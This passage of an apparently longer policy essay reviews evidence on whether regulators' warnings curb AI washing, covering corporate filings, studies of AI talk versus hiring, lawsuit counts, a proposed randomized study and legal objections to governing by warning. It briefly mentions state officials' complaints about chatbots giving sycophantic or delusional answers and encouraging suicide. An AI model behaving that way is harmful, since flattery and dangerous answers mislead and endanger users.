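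Comparing companies that received warning letters with companies that did not would make the letters look more effective than they are. Agencies usually write to the worst offenders, and very bad advertising often improves or disappears without a letter, because customers complain or the business fails.

### What companies write about AI risks

Every listed US company files an annual report, called a Form 10-K, that must describe its business and most significant risks. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, covering 2020 to 2024 and over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

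The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%, while the share that mentioned it in their business description rose from 12% to nearly 25%. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in their business description, and 7% did the reverse.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may reflect the SEC's scrutiny of AI washing. A company afraid of overclaiming would find it safer to mention AI as a danger than as an achievement. But a bank that uses little AI can still have real concerns about criminals who use it, and banking was one of the sectors where risk disclosures grew fastest. Regardless of what the SEC's chairman says, lawyers also add risks to filings because an omission can help shareholders who sue later.

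The share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere in their filings was 19% for 2022, 35% for 2023 and 51% for 2024. Most companies filed their 2023 reports in early 2024, after a full year of ChatGPT and within weeks of Gensler's speeches, so the figures would look much the same whether the speeches had a large effect or none. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) found that more than half of the companies it analysed described risks from changing AI law, "perhaps" because of regulators' comments and Biden's order. Companies could warn investors that regulation might hurt them without changing any product.

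The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies' filings for 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, averaging 11 and 8 sentences per filing, compared with 5 for risks to society. Much of the language was boilerplate. The largest technology companies tended to blame third parties for possible harms and rarely acknowledged that their own systems might cause them. No company in the sample disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities.

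Companies seem to have increased the amount of disclosure more than its quality. SEC staff had said in June 2024 that they would look for company-specific disclosure rather than boilerplate, and companies filed most of these reports the following winter. But the close reading covered only one year and did not systematically measure boilerplate, so the filings may still have been more specific than earlier ones.

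Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 7,800 corporate filings in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. According to *Regulating AI Washing* (2026), a survey of recent research in The Regulatory Review, they found that about two-thirds of AI disclosures stressed benefits and left out significant risks, such as service outages. Gensler had asked for both honest claims and disclosure of specific risks.

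### The largest companies in 2026

Annual filings miss what companies say on their websites, so *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of documents. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. For each company, the researchers collected the annual report and any other document that discussed AI risks or AI governance, 539 documents in all. An AI model coded each relevant passage against a list of 24 risks, and people checked every result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed, even if it described no response.

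Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination in 85% of cases but misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) in only 15%.

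Regulators have warned about biased AI for longer than about most other AI harms, so companies may be discussing the risks that officials have raised. Discrimination also has a longer record of lawsuits and press coverage, which could produce the same pattern even without the warnings.

The study covers a single point in time, early 2026, so it cannot show whether acknowledgement rose after a warning, although repeating it could. Sampling by stock market value also left out several leading AI developers that were privately held and have received some of the most pointed official messages about chatbots. Saeri and colleagues add that a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a statement as a gesture and do nothing. Their data therefore does not justify inferring a chilling effect from silence or compliance from an acknowledgement.

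### Talk and investment

A better test of honesty compares a company's claims with its actions, as *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) did for 721 US companies from 2016 to mid-2024. "AI talk" was the weight of AI terms in executives' prepared remarks on quarterly calls with investors, after an AI model filtered out remarks that weren't about the company's own current AI work. "AI walk" was the share of the company's jobs that involved AI, based on employees' online résumés.

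Li found that companies' talk about AI did not predict AI hiring, even two years later. It did not predict later AI patents either, though hiring did. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) summarises a contrasting study of annual filings from 2010 to 2023, in which a 1% increase in AI-skilled employees raised the likelihood of AI disclosure by 0.6%, and companies that disclosed AI grew faster afterwards.

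The two results are compatible. In a later poster on the same work, Li reports that companies that talk more about AI tend to employ more AI staff, because large, well-funded companies do more of both. The link disappears when Li compares each company only with its own past. An investor can therefore learn something from which companies discuss AI, but little from a company suddenly discussing it more.

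The poster also counts 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases are not necessarily fraud, because Li was by then measuring talk about future plans, and a company can abandon a plan it honestly held. Some companies may also have trained existing staff whose résumés never changed.

Li shows why executives might ignore a warning. A typical increase in AI talk (one standard deviation) raised the share price by 0.2% over three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $20 million, nearly ninety times the $225,000 that Delphia paid the SEC. Within a year the effect had turned into a loss of 1.9%. But an executive about to sell shares may not care about the later loss, and the initial gain was about seven times larger shortly before a company offered shares.

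In Li's sample, executives whose pay depended heavily on the share price began to talk more about AI two quarters after ChatGPT's release, but their companies did not hire more. This was in spring 2023, just after Atleson's post on exaggerated claims. It is weak evidence that the post failed, because Atleson was addressing advertisers and the sample excluded technology companies. It does show that the incentive to exaggerate was growing while the FTC was warning against exaggeration. Gensler's speeches came too near the end of Li's data for a fair test of their effect.

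A similar gap between AI rhetoric and investment appears in China, where neither the FTC nor the SEC polices most companies' claims. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied companies listed on China's domestic stock markets from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured rhetoric by combining the frequency of AI terms in financial reports with an AI model's score for exaggeration in investor slides. They measured real investment using patents, capitalised AI assets and the pay of technical staff. Rhetoric did not predict investment to a statistically significant degree, and the gap was wider among companies that struggled to raise money. Wen and Guo tested their results against the arrival of ChatGPT, not a regulator's warning, so they did not estimate the effect of a warning.

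A study of warnings would also have to rule out competition as a cause. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) ranked each US company against its peers twice, by how much it wrote or said about its AI investment and by the share of its employees with AI skills. A company that ranked higher on disclosure than on staff was "washing", and one that ranked lower was "hushing", or understating its AI. Ju found more washing where rivals spent more on research. A one-standard-deviation increase in this competitive pressure moved the gap between the two ranks by about 0.8 of a step on a ten-step scale, a modest effect. In a newer abstract of the paper, the effect disappears among companies with a strong interest in keeping their technology secret.

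Ju's method ranks companies relative to one another, so it would miss some effects of a warning. If a speech led every company to cut its AI claims by a fifth, the rankings and the measured amount of AI washing would stay the same.

### How investors and customers react

Warnings may also work through the reactions of others, such as investors, and the evidence for this is more direct. Zhang, Smales and Chan (2025), in *When the Watchdog Speaks*, studied two decades of SEC press releases and found that share prices fell by about 0.8% in the week after releases about enforcement, and by more for speculative companies.

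*The Cost of AI Washing* (Zhang and Damani, 2026) includes a comparison group, which most of this research lacks. It compares the prices of AI-branded cryptocurrency tokens with those of similar tokens without the branding around three SEC actions over AI washing in 2024 and 2025. The SEC had not accused the tokens' issuers of anything in those actions. The AI tokens fell significantly more after the early actions, but the reaction had weakened by the third. Zhang and Damani attribute the weaker reaction to investors learning quickly, though investors may also have concluded that the SEC would not target crypto. Because the study measures prices, it does not show whether any issuer changed what it said.

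Consumers seem to care less about false claims of using AI. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to judge a fictional health insurer, varying whether it claimed to use AI and whether it did. Participants thought no worse of an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI than of one that truthfully did, but they thought considerably worse of one that used AI and denied it. The researchers did not test warnings, but their result suggests that few customers will punish AI washing, and that a company that responds to a warning by hiding its AI risks customers thinking worse of it.

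### A simulation of policy

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, simulated what policy might do about AI washing in China. They report that a combination of policy tools can improve the market's equilibrium. They used agent-based modelling, which simulates companies that follow rules chosen by the modellers. If those rules make the companies respond to inspections or damage to their reputation, they will. The results can show which assumptions matter, but they are not observations of real companies under inspection.

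The same researchers also analysed real annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2024. They trained a language model to sort sentences about AI into concrete ones, such as a number of patents, and descriptive ones, such as a commitment to developing AI. Reports with more descriptive sentences scored higher for AI washing. If a warning led a company to replace a risky figure with a vague aspiration, its score would rise even though it had deleted a possibly false claim. With Ju's measure, the same edit might leave the score almost unchanged.

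### Reconciling the counts of lawsuits

Lawyers often cite the growing number of securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading statements, as a sign of how common AI washing is, but published counts of these suits differ.

| Counted by | 2023 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | | 16 | 15 |
| NERA | | 17 | 18 |
| Ram, a lawyer | 7 | 17 | |

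The economic consulting firms Cornerstone Research and NERA give different figures for 2026. Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) has the lower one, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports NERA's. *AI-washing moves from hype to liability* (Ram, 2026) gives the same 2025 figure as NERA.

The two consulting firms' counts differ by one case in 2025 and three in early 2026, as one would expect when each firm decides for itself whether a complaint is "AI-related". Neither count is limited to AI washing. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the largest share of Cornerstone's 2026 cases centred on AI development, followed by data centres and AI hardware. A suit over a delayed data centre, for example, may not involve any exaggeration of what an AI can do.

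Filings are also rising less steeply than their annual pace suggests. CFO Dive points out that they were on pace to nearly double in 2026, but Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* shows that 12 of the 16 cases in 2025 came in the first half. The first half of 2026 had 15, an increase of a quarter. NERA (2026) counted 18 cases in those six months, about 15% of the 118 federal class actions it recorded.

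These numbers are weak evidence of whether warnings work. Shareholders generally sue after a share price falls, so a bad month for AI stocks can produce more suits without any more lying. The suits matter more as another possible reason for companies' caution. Alston & Bird tells clients that less government enforcement does not mean less litigation risk. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* found 23 AI-related SEC actions in federal court since 2000, only three of them against public companies, all small. That count leaves out cases the SEC settled administratively, such as Delphia's. Even so, a large company that tones down its AI claims in 2026 probably has more reason to fear a shareholder suit than an SEC action.

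### Evidence from other fields

Cybersecurity is the closest parallel to the SEC's statements on AI. The agency's staff issued non-binding guidance on disclosing cyber risks in 2011, and the SEC adopted binding rules in 2023. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite several studies in which companies expanded their cyber disclosures after SEC guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. If AI follows the same course, speeches and staff letters will lengthen companies' risk sections well before making them informative.

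Warning letters have a better record when they concern a specific false claim. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FTC wrote to hundreds of sellers of unproven treatments and reported that nearly all of them quickly corrected their claims. The circumstances favoured compliance because the letters quoted the offending words, set a short deadline and concerned plainly illegal claims. The FTC was also assessing its own work, and because it looked at advertisements, it could have missed sellers who deleted a cure claim from their websites but still made it in private messages.

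Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Recalls, Availability, and Content of Dietary Supplements Following FDA Warning Letters*, followed 31 supplements that the FDA had warned about because they contained prohibited stimulants. Only one manufacturer had recalled its product. An average of about six years after the letters, nine supplements were still on sale, and several of those still contained a prohibited ingredient. The other 22 were no longer sold, but supplement brands come and go, and without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have disappeared anyway. Companies apparently find it much easier to comply with a letter by editing a web page than by reformulating a product, and the same is likely true of AI developers editing a web page rather than retraining a model.

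Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had a poor compliance history or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

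Threats can still produce commitments. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies when state regulators threatened their industry, or even another one. Together, the two studies suggest that threats get companies to publish plans and that regular inspection gets them to carry those plans out.

This is a reason to doubt the commitments that AI companies make after a letter from 42 attorneys general. But environmental inspectors visit factories and measure emissions, while no US agency routinely inspects AI models in this way, so the study can't show what close surveillance of AI developers would achieve. Regulators may also threaten the facilities they trust least, which would explain part of the poor follow-through.

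### Testing for a chilling effect

A regulator's statement has a chilling effect when it causes a company to give up lawful conduct. A seller that drops an untested accuracy figure is complying with the law. A company that says a warning worries it but carries on has not been chilled, and neither has one that would have ended the product anyway.

Of the cases described earlier, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors comes closest to showing a chilling effect. The company gave up a lawful activity and mentioned regulators' questions, but it also faced lawsuits and a new state law at the time, so nobody can say how much the regulators contributed to the decision.

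OpenAI's withdrawal of its free detector for AI-written text does not meet the test for a chilling effect, despite its timing. The FTC published its post on suspicious claims for such tools in July 2023, and OpenAI took down the detector later that month. Offering it was presumably lawful, since OpenAI had never advertised it as reliable. But OpenAI gave the tool's low accuracy as its reason, which was sufficient on its own. Rytr's review generator also fails the test, because it was ended by a binding order rather than a warning.

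Most statements about chilling are predictions, and many come from people with a financial interest. After the SEC's first two AI-washing settlements, a law firm predicted in a note on JD Supra that companies would describe their AI more cautiously and might review their marketing in advance. Quinn Emanuel's *Government & Regulatory Litigation Update* (2024) included the heading "Businesses Should Scrub Public Statements". Law firms charge for such reviews. A review could also have any of the four outcomes. For example, it helps the client comply if the lawyer removes false claims, but it has a chilling effect if the lawyer removes everything specific.

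Milev reports in *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation* that about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their 2025 annual filings, up from 28% in 2021. The warnings clearly did not stop large companies from discussing AI, but they may have stopped some from publishing particular test results, which a count of companies that mention AI would not show.

Ju's "hushing" measure comes closer to capturing a chilling effect, because it identifies companies that do more AI work than they disclose. But companies also hush to keep secrets from competitors. Bertomeu's model in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts another source of strategic silence. Investors now use AI tools to read company disclosures, and because those tools sometimes invent information, investors trust what they read less and have more trouble spotting companies that stay silent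 for strategic reasons. More companies then stay silent. That increase would have begun with ChatGPT, just before Atleson's post, so researchers comparing disclosure before and after 2023 could mistake it for fear of the FTC.

Internal testing for bias is probably the most important activity at risk and the hardest to observe. A company that tests its hiring tool creates records that a regulator can demand, so a nervous lawyer might prefer that it not test. Atleson's advice encouraged testing, because he told sellers to learn about biased results before launch. If a company's bias report disappears from its website, an archive can show when it was removed, but not whether the company stopped testing or only stopped publishing. If it only stopped publishing, users may be no worse protected than before.

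Companies' own accounts can also be biased, because a company that opposes regulation has a reason to report that warnings are chilling it, and a company under investigation has a reason to report that it is complying. Parrillo's interviews reduced this problem by including officials, campaigners and people who had left their jobs, but interviews show how companies reason, not how often warnings lead them to give things up. The worked example, in which a company drops an honest claim out of fear, is therefore still a prediction from arithmetic, and none of the studies described here measures how often this happens.

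### A study that could settle it

An agency could answer much of the question by choosing at random which companies to warn. For example, if the FTC found 600 sellers making similar doubtful claims about AI, it could send warning letters to 300 of them, chosen at random. It probably lacks the staff to pursue all 600 at once, so random selection would be no less fair than its usual way of choosing. The agency would hold back any press release until the study ended, so that the other 300 stayed unwarned for as long as possible.

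Researchers would record each seller's claims before the letters and a year later. In an invented example, misleading claims might fall from 40% to 15% of products among sellers that got a letter, and from 40% to 30% among the others. The letters would then have caused a fall of 15 percentage points, not the 25 that a before-and-after comparison suggests. The same records would measure the chilling effect. If well-supported claims fell from 60% to 48% among the recipients and from 60% to 58% among the others, the letters would have reduced well-supported claims by 10 percentage points.

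The researchers would also have to test the products to tell whether a company had improved its detector or only reworded its advertisement. They would need about 290 companies in each group to detect a fall in misleading claims from 30% to 20% at the usual statistical standards. The FTC's ten letters about fake reviews in 2025 were too few to show an effect of that size. But the agency can write to hundreds of companies at once, as it did in 2021, when it sent notices about endorsements to more than 700.

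A recipient's lawyer might alert other clients, in which case unwarned sellers would improve too and the study would slightly understate the effect of the letters. The study would also measure only private letters, and a chairman's speech may work differently.

Researchers who can't persuade an agency to choose at random which companies to warn could look for an existing comparison group. Saeri and colleagues cite a UK climate rule that made listed companies report their emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The rule was binding, but the same method would work for a warning that reached only some companies.

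Mayer Brown (2024) reports that in late 2023 the SEC asked various investment advisers for information about their use of AI. If the SEC released their names, researchers could compare those advisers' later advertising with that of similar firms that got no request. The SEC's comment letters are easier to use because they are already public. Researchers could match companies whose letters questioned a claim about AI with companies that made similar claims and got no such question, then check whether each company's next filing became more accurate, became vaguer or dropped the subject.

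## Legal objections to governing by warning

Some companies, judges and legal scholars question whether an agency may issue warnings, which researchers who measure compliance usually take for granted. They object that an agency can use warnings to make rules without following the required procedure, that companies cannot tell from a warning what the law forbids, and that officials can use warnings to suppress speech.

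Atleson's February 2023 post and the December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general, both discussed in earlier sections, show how far these objections reach. Atleson told advertisers not to exaggerate what their AI products do. The attorneys general told thirteen companies to curb their chatbots' "sycophantic" and "delusional" answers.

### Rules without rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed in 1946, governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and explain its final choice. Congress exempted interpretive rules, in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy. Agencies rely on these exemptions when they publish guidance without inviting comments. Critics argue that this lets them avoid the procedure altogether:

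1. An agency that wants to bind the public has to go through notice and comment.
2. A document binds the public if companies must obey it in practice, whatever the agency calls it.
3. Companies must in practice obey some warnings, because resisting would cost them more than giving in.
4. Those warnings are therefore rules that the agency made unlawfully, and a court should set them aside.

The best authority for the claim that practical effect counts is *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of the challenges to agencies. Under a 1992 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, states had to add regular monitoring to a plant's air pollution permit if the existing standard required none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that told states to also review the monitoring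 in existing standards and add more where they found it inadequate. Power companies complained that state officials were using the guidance to insist on instruments that measure smoke continuously, even where the standard called only for a trained observer to look at it.

The EPA replied that the guidance was not binding, citing a final paragraph that said so. The judges dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate and wrote of the rest, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." They set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its rule without the required procedure. They also wrote that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, handles it like a formal rule, bases enforcement actions on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that a permit will be invalid unless it follows the document.

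All of these signs concern what the agency does with the document, not whether a company is afraid to ignore it. *Appalachian Power* therefore does not support the claim that a warning becomes a rule whenever it is expensive to resist.

Atleson's post would easily pass this test. The FTC issues no permits to AI sellers, so it could not withhold one from a company that ignored him. Its later cases against exaggerated claims relied on Section 5 and existing rules, not on the post. His May 2023 warning about cuts to AI ethics staff would have been easier to challenge if the FTC had ever treated such cuts as a violation in themselves.

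The letter from the state attorneys general falls outside the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which covers only federal agencies. A company could look for a similar argument under a state's procedural law. If FTC staff had sent the same letter, the federal act would apply, but the company would probably never get to argue the point.

### A letter that nobody could appeal

Some telemarketers use "soundboard" software, which lets an agent play recorded clips during a call instead of speaking. In 2009 FTC staff advised a company called Call Assistant that the agency's restrictions on robocalls did not cover such calls. Consumers then complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, and staff learned that some agents were using the software to hold several conversations at once. In November 2016 staff revoked the advice and gave the industry six months to comply. A trade association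 sued, arguing that the FTC had changed a rule without notice and comment.

In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to an FTC staff letter by two votes to one, without deciding whether the association was right. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can generally challenge only "final agency action", which means a completed agency decision that fixes someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The majority held that the agency had not completed its decision, because the letter gave only the staff's opinion and the commissioners had never voted on it.

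The FTC's regulations supported the majority. When the Commission itself gives advice, it promises not to proceed against a company that disclosed all the facts and relied on the advice in good faith. Staff advice includes no such promise, and the Commission can rescind it without notice. The association could still ask the commissioners for their own opinion or wait to see whether they voted to sue someone.

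Judge Patricia Millett, dissenting, thought neither option was much use. The FTC's lawyer admitted in court that the Commission had no duty to answer. Staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the agency's website, and the Commission had never used one of its own to review a staff opinion. A company that disagreed with the staff had to shrink or close its business, or carry on and risk penalties. Millett argued that an agency sure enough to demand compliance by a fixed date should have to defend its view in court.

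The majority conceded that the FTC might use the letter as evidence that a company had knowingly broken the robocall rule. The letter could therefore later help prove a case against a company that could not challenge it. The majority answered that ignoring the letter did not by itself trigger any penalty.

The best reply to Millett is in a footnote to the majority opinion. If companies could sue over every informal opinion, staff would give less advice, and it would take longer and cost more to prepare. Judges would also have to rule on abstract disputes with few facts. This reply is persuasive when a company has asked for guidance, as Call Assistant had, but less so when nobody requested the warning. The soundboard companies were also unsympathetic challengers, because Call Assistant had not mentioned simultaneous calls in its request and the industry had not corrected the omission.

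The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019, according to Mauro and Coyle's *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'* (2019). Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC opinion applying TSR robocall consent requirement* (2018) reports that the FTC had already published a blog post whose title suggested that the dismissal bolstered its staff's position. The appeals court had not endorsed that position, and it had vacated the lower court's ruling that did.

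A challenge to an FTC warning letter about a model would probably fail for the same reason. The D.C. Circuit has held that warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration are not final agency action, partly because the agency's manual describes them as a step before enforcement. A federal version of the attorneys general's letter would therefore survive only because courts would not review it. A challenger could more easily argue that a policy statement the commissioners had voted on, such as the FTC's proposal on accuracy, is the agency's own decision, but would still have to show that it has legal consequences.

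Lawyers cannot be sure when a court will hear a challenge to informal guidance. The D.C. Circuit (2011) allowed a challenge to EPA guidance on ozone, but the D.C. Circuit (2019) dismissed a challenge to an EPA memo, and the D.C. Circuit (2020) called the question "seemingly labyrinthine" before dismissing another challenge. In *Appalachian Power*, EPA used guidance to tell state officials what to put in permits that companies needed to stay in business. The FTC has no comparable power over AI developers, which makes its warnings weaker but also harder to challenge.

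*Life in the Law's Shadow* (Blevins, 2016) argues that an agency's threat can deprive someone of liberty or property, so the Constitution should require the agency to offer a hearing once it has made the threat. Ethan Blevins is a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government. He describes the case of John Duarte, a California farmer who ploughed 450 acres to plant wheat. The Army Corps of Engineers told Duarte to stop until he had a wetlands permit, which would take two years and cost $270,000. If he ignored the demand and later lost in court, he risked fines of $37,500 a day. He could not get a hearing first.

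Giving a hearing to everyone who receives a warning would make warnings much slower and more expensive to issue, and agencies might respond by suing more often. The case for a hearing is also much weaker when the threat is smaller. Duarte faced ruinous daily fines, while an AI seller that ignores a warning under Section 5 usually risks an order to stop. But a state letter can pose a greater threat than an FTC letter, because many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation.

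### What a company can be expected to know

The fair notice objection rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars the government from punishing anyone under a law that does not make clear to an ordinary person what it forbids. The FTC Act's ban on "unfair" and "deceptive" practices does not specify how many tests a model needs before launch. The FTC has mostly filled that gap with posts, complaints and settlements, none of which decides a legal question. Critics argue that a company penalised for missing a standard found only in those documents never had fair notice.

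The hotel company Wyndham made a version of this argument after hackers broke into its computers three times and the FTC sued it for unfair security practices. Wyndham claimed a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" which practices Section 5 required. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disagreed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Courts demand that degree of certainty when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, because an agency may choose a stricter reading than a judge would. But Wyndham had argued that no FTC reading deserved deference. The judges therefore interpreted the statute themselves and held that Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant, which it had if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

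The facts made it easy for Wyndham to foresee that its security might be unlawful. The FTC accused the company of having no firewall at critical points, leaving some customer files unencrypted, and letting some hotels keep the default passwords on their systems. The judges said Wyndham should certainly have realised the legal risk after the second break-in.

The best reply to the fair-notice objection is that informal statements give more notice than silence. The Third Circuit relied on such statements in the FTC's case against Wyndham. It pointed to a 2007 FTC guidebook that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption. The guidebook did not say that Section 5 required any of them, but it could have helped Wyndham see the risk. Earlier FTC complaints also helped, because the commissioners vote on complaints and one complaint closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. The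 judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders gave little notice, since the companies that sign them admit no liability and the terms mostly concern future conduct.

The judges were uneasy about expecting a company in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. The FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency does. That answer is more convincing for AI sellers today, because law firms summarise each new warning for their clients within days. But the FTC can also cite a warning as evidence that a careless seller had notice.

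In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that an FTC order was too vague to enforce. LabMD was a medical testing company whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing patients' personal information. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The court ruled against the order even though it assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's security had been unfair.

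In LabMD v. FTC, the Eleventh Circuit used a hypothetical hearing to show why the FTC's data-security order was too vague to enforce. The FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway, the agency can come back for y and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. LabMD could have owed up to $41,484 for each day of violation, and the judges thought that penalties for breaking such an imprecise order might violate due process.

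*LabMD v. FTC* concerned an order, so it does not forbid an agency to give vague advice, but it does limit how the agency can use that advice. The Eleventh Circuit wrote that the FTC establishes that a practice is unfair either by making a rule or by winning a case, and that its standards must come from the Constitution, statutes or court-made law. On that view, a blog post cannot add to the requirements of Section 5. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, noted that most of the FTC's data-security settlements contained language similar to the order's and were now in doubt.

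The FTC's orders on AI claims are less open to legal objection. The Workado order, for example, prohibits an identifiable act, which is making a claim without support, although two experts could still disagree about how much testing is enough.

The fair-notice objection is weak against Atleson's post, because sellers already had to have evidence for their advertising claims, and a company that promises 98% accuracy without testing for it can foresee that a court might object. Sending the attorneys general's letter raised no fair-notice problem, because it punished nobody. But a state would have trouble defending a penalty for ignoring some of the letter's demands, such as those on delusional answers and on separating revenue decisions from safety ones. To avoid the objection, a state would have to prove that a particular design harmed users under a law that already covered such harm. It could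 then use the letter as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment objection applies to state and federal officials alike, and in some cases a company or speaker can raise it without waiting for a final decision. It runs as follows:

1. Government may not punish or suppress speech because officials dislike it.
2. Officials may not get round that ban by threatening a private company until it does the suppressing for them.
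3. A warning can amount to such a threat even if the official has no formal power over the speech and never acts on it.
4. An official who issues such a warning therefore violates the First Amendment.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission on youth morality had acted unconstitutionally by using informal warnings to pressure book distributors. The commission wrote to distributors naming books and magazines it considered unsuitable for the young, and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited afterwards, and a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Goldwater Institute (2024), a libertarian legal group, noted in a brief that the commission had no formal regulatory power and relied on "informal sanctions".

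The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, issued letters in 2018 encouraging insurers and banks to consider the risks of doing business with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that they had to assume the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether Vullo had done what the NRA alleged.

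Under *Vullo*, a claim can proceed if the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably convey a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts have looked at the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that these factors were only "guideposts".

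The reply to this objection is that officials also need to speak. According to the Court's official summary, reproduced by FindLaw, the Free Speech Clause does not apply when government expresses its own views. Officials may criticise an industry harshly and try to change its behaviour. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line as falling between trying to "convince" and trying to "coerce". An agency must also be able to announce that it intends to enforce a law, because otherwise companies would get no warning before a lawsuit.

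That line is hard to apply because what a statement means depends on who makes it. Álvarez Ugarte recalls that in the 1970s Richard Wiley, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wanted broadcasters to reserve some evening hours for family viewing. They quickly did so, though Wiley later described his message to them as "Here are some thoughts I have". An angry letter from a lone senator may have much less power over an online retailer. Álvarez Ugarte adds that courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated regulatory threats as a legal problem, so this objection is largely American.

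### Why advertising and editorial choices differ

Coercion violates the First Amendment only if officials use it against speech that the amendment protects. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and does not mislead, so government may ban misleading advertisements outright. When Atleson threatened action against sellers who made false claims about AI, he was targeting speech that Congress had already lawfully banned.

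The Constitution protects honest advertising, though less than political speech, so a seller who drops a true claim out of fear of the FTC has lost protected speech. But Atleson was not targeting true claims, and *Vullo* requires a threat meant to punish or suppress speech, so his post would survive this objection too.

Editorial choices, such as which articles a newspaper prints, have much stronger protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it reasoned that a social network also makes expressive choices when it decides which users' posts to show in its main feeds, and that government may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. A developer can argue that it makes the same kind of choice when it decides how its model should discuss abortion or immigration.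 Courts have not settled how far that argument extends to model-generated text.

Under these rules, the safety demands in the attorneys general's letter would probably survive a challenge, but a demand aimed at a model's opinions probably would not. The letter reads like a threat because it set a deadline and came from officials with the power to sue. But officials may threaten to enforce a valid law, and *Vullo* does not protect a company from a warning about defective products or about chatbots that encourage suicide. The demand to stop "delusional" answers is more open to challenge. If it reached a model's opinions on disputed questions, and a court treated those opinions as the developer's speech, the states would have to defend the demand under the strict rules for editorial choices.

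### Who can sue

A company can challenge a regulator's threat, but companies rarely want a public fight with their regulator. People whose speech is removed have more reason to sue but more difficulty getting into court. The case Álvarez Ugarte analysed, over government pressure on social media companies, reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. The justices ruled 6–3 that two states and five social media users could not seek an injunction (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*).

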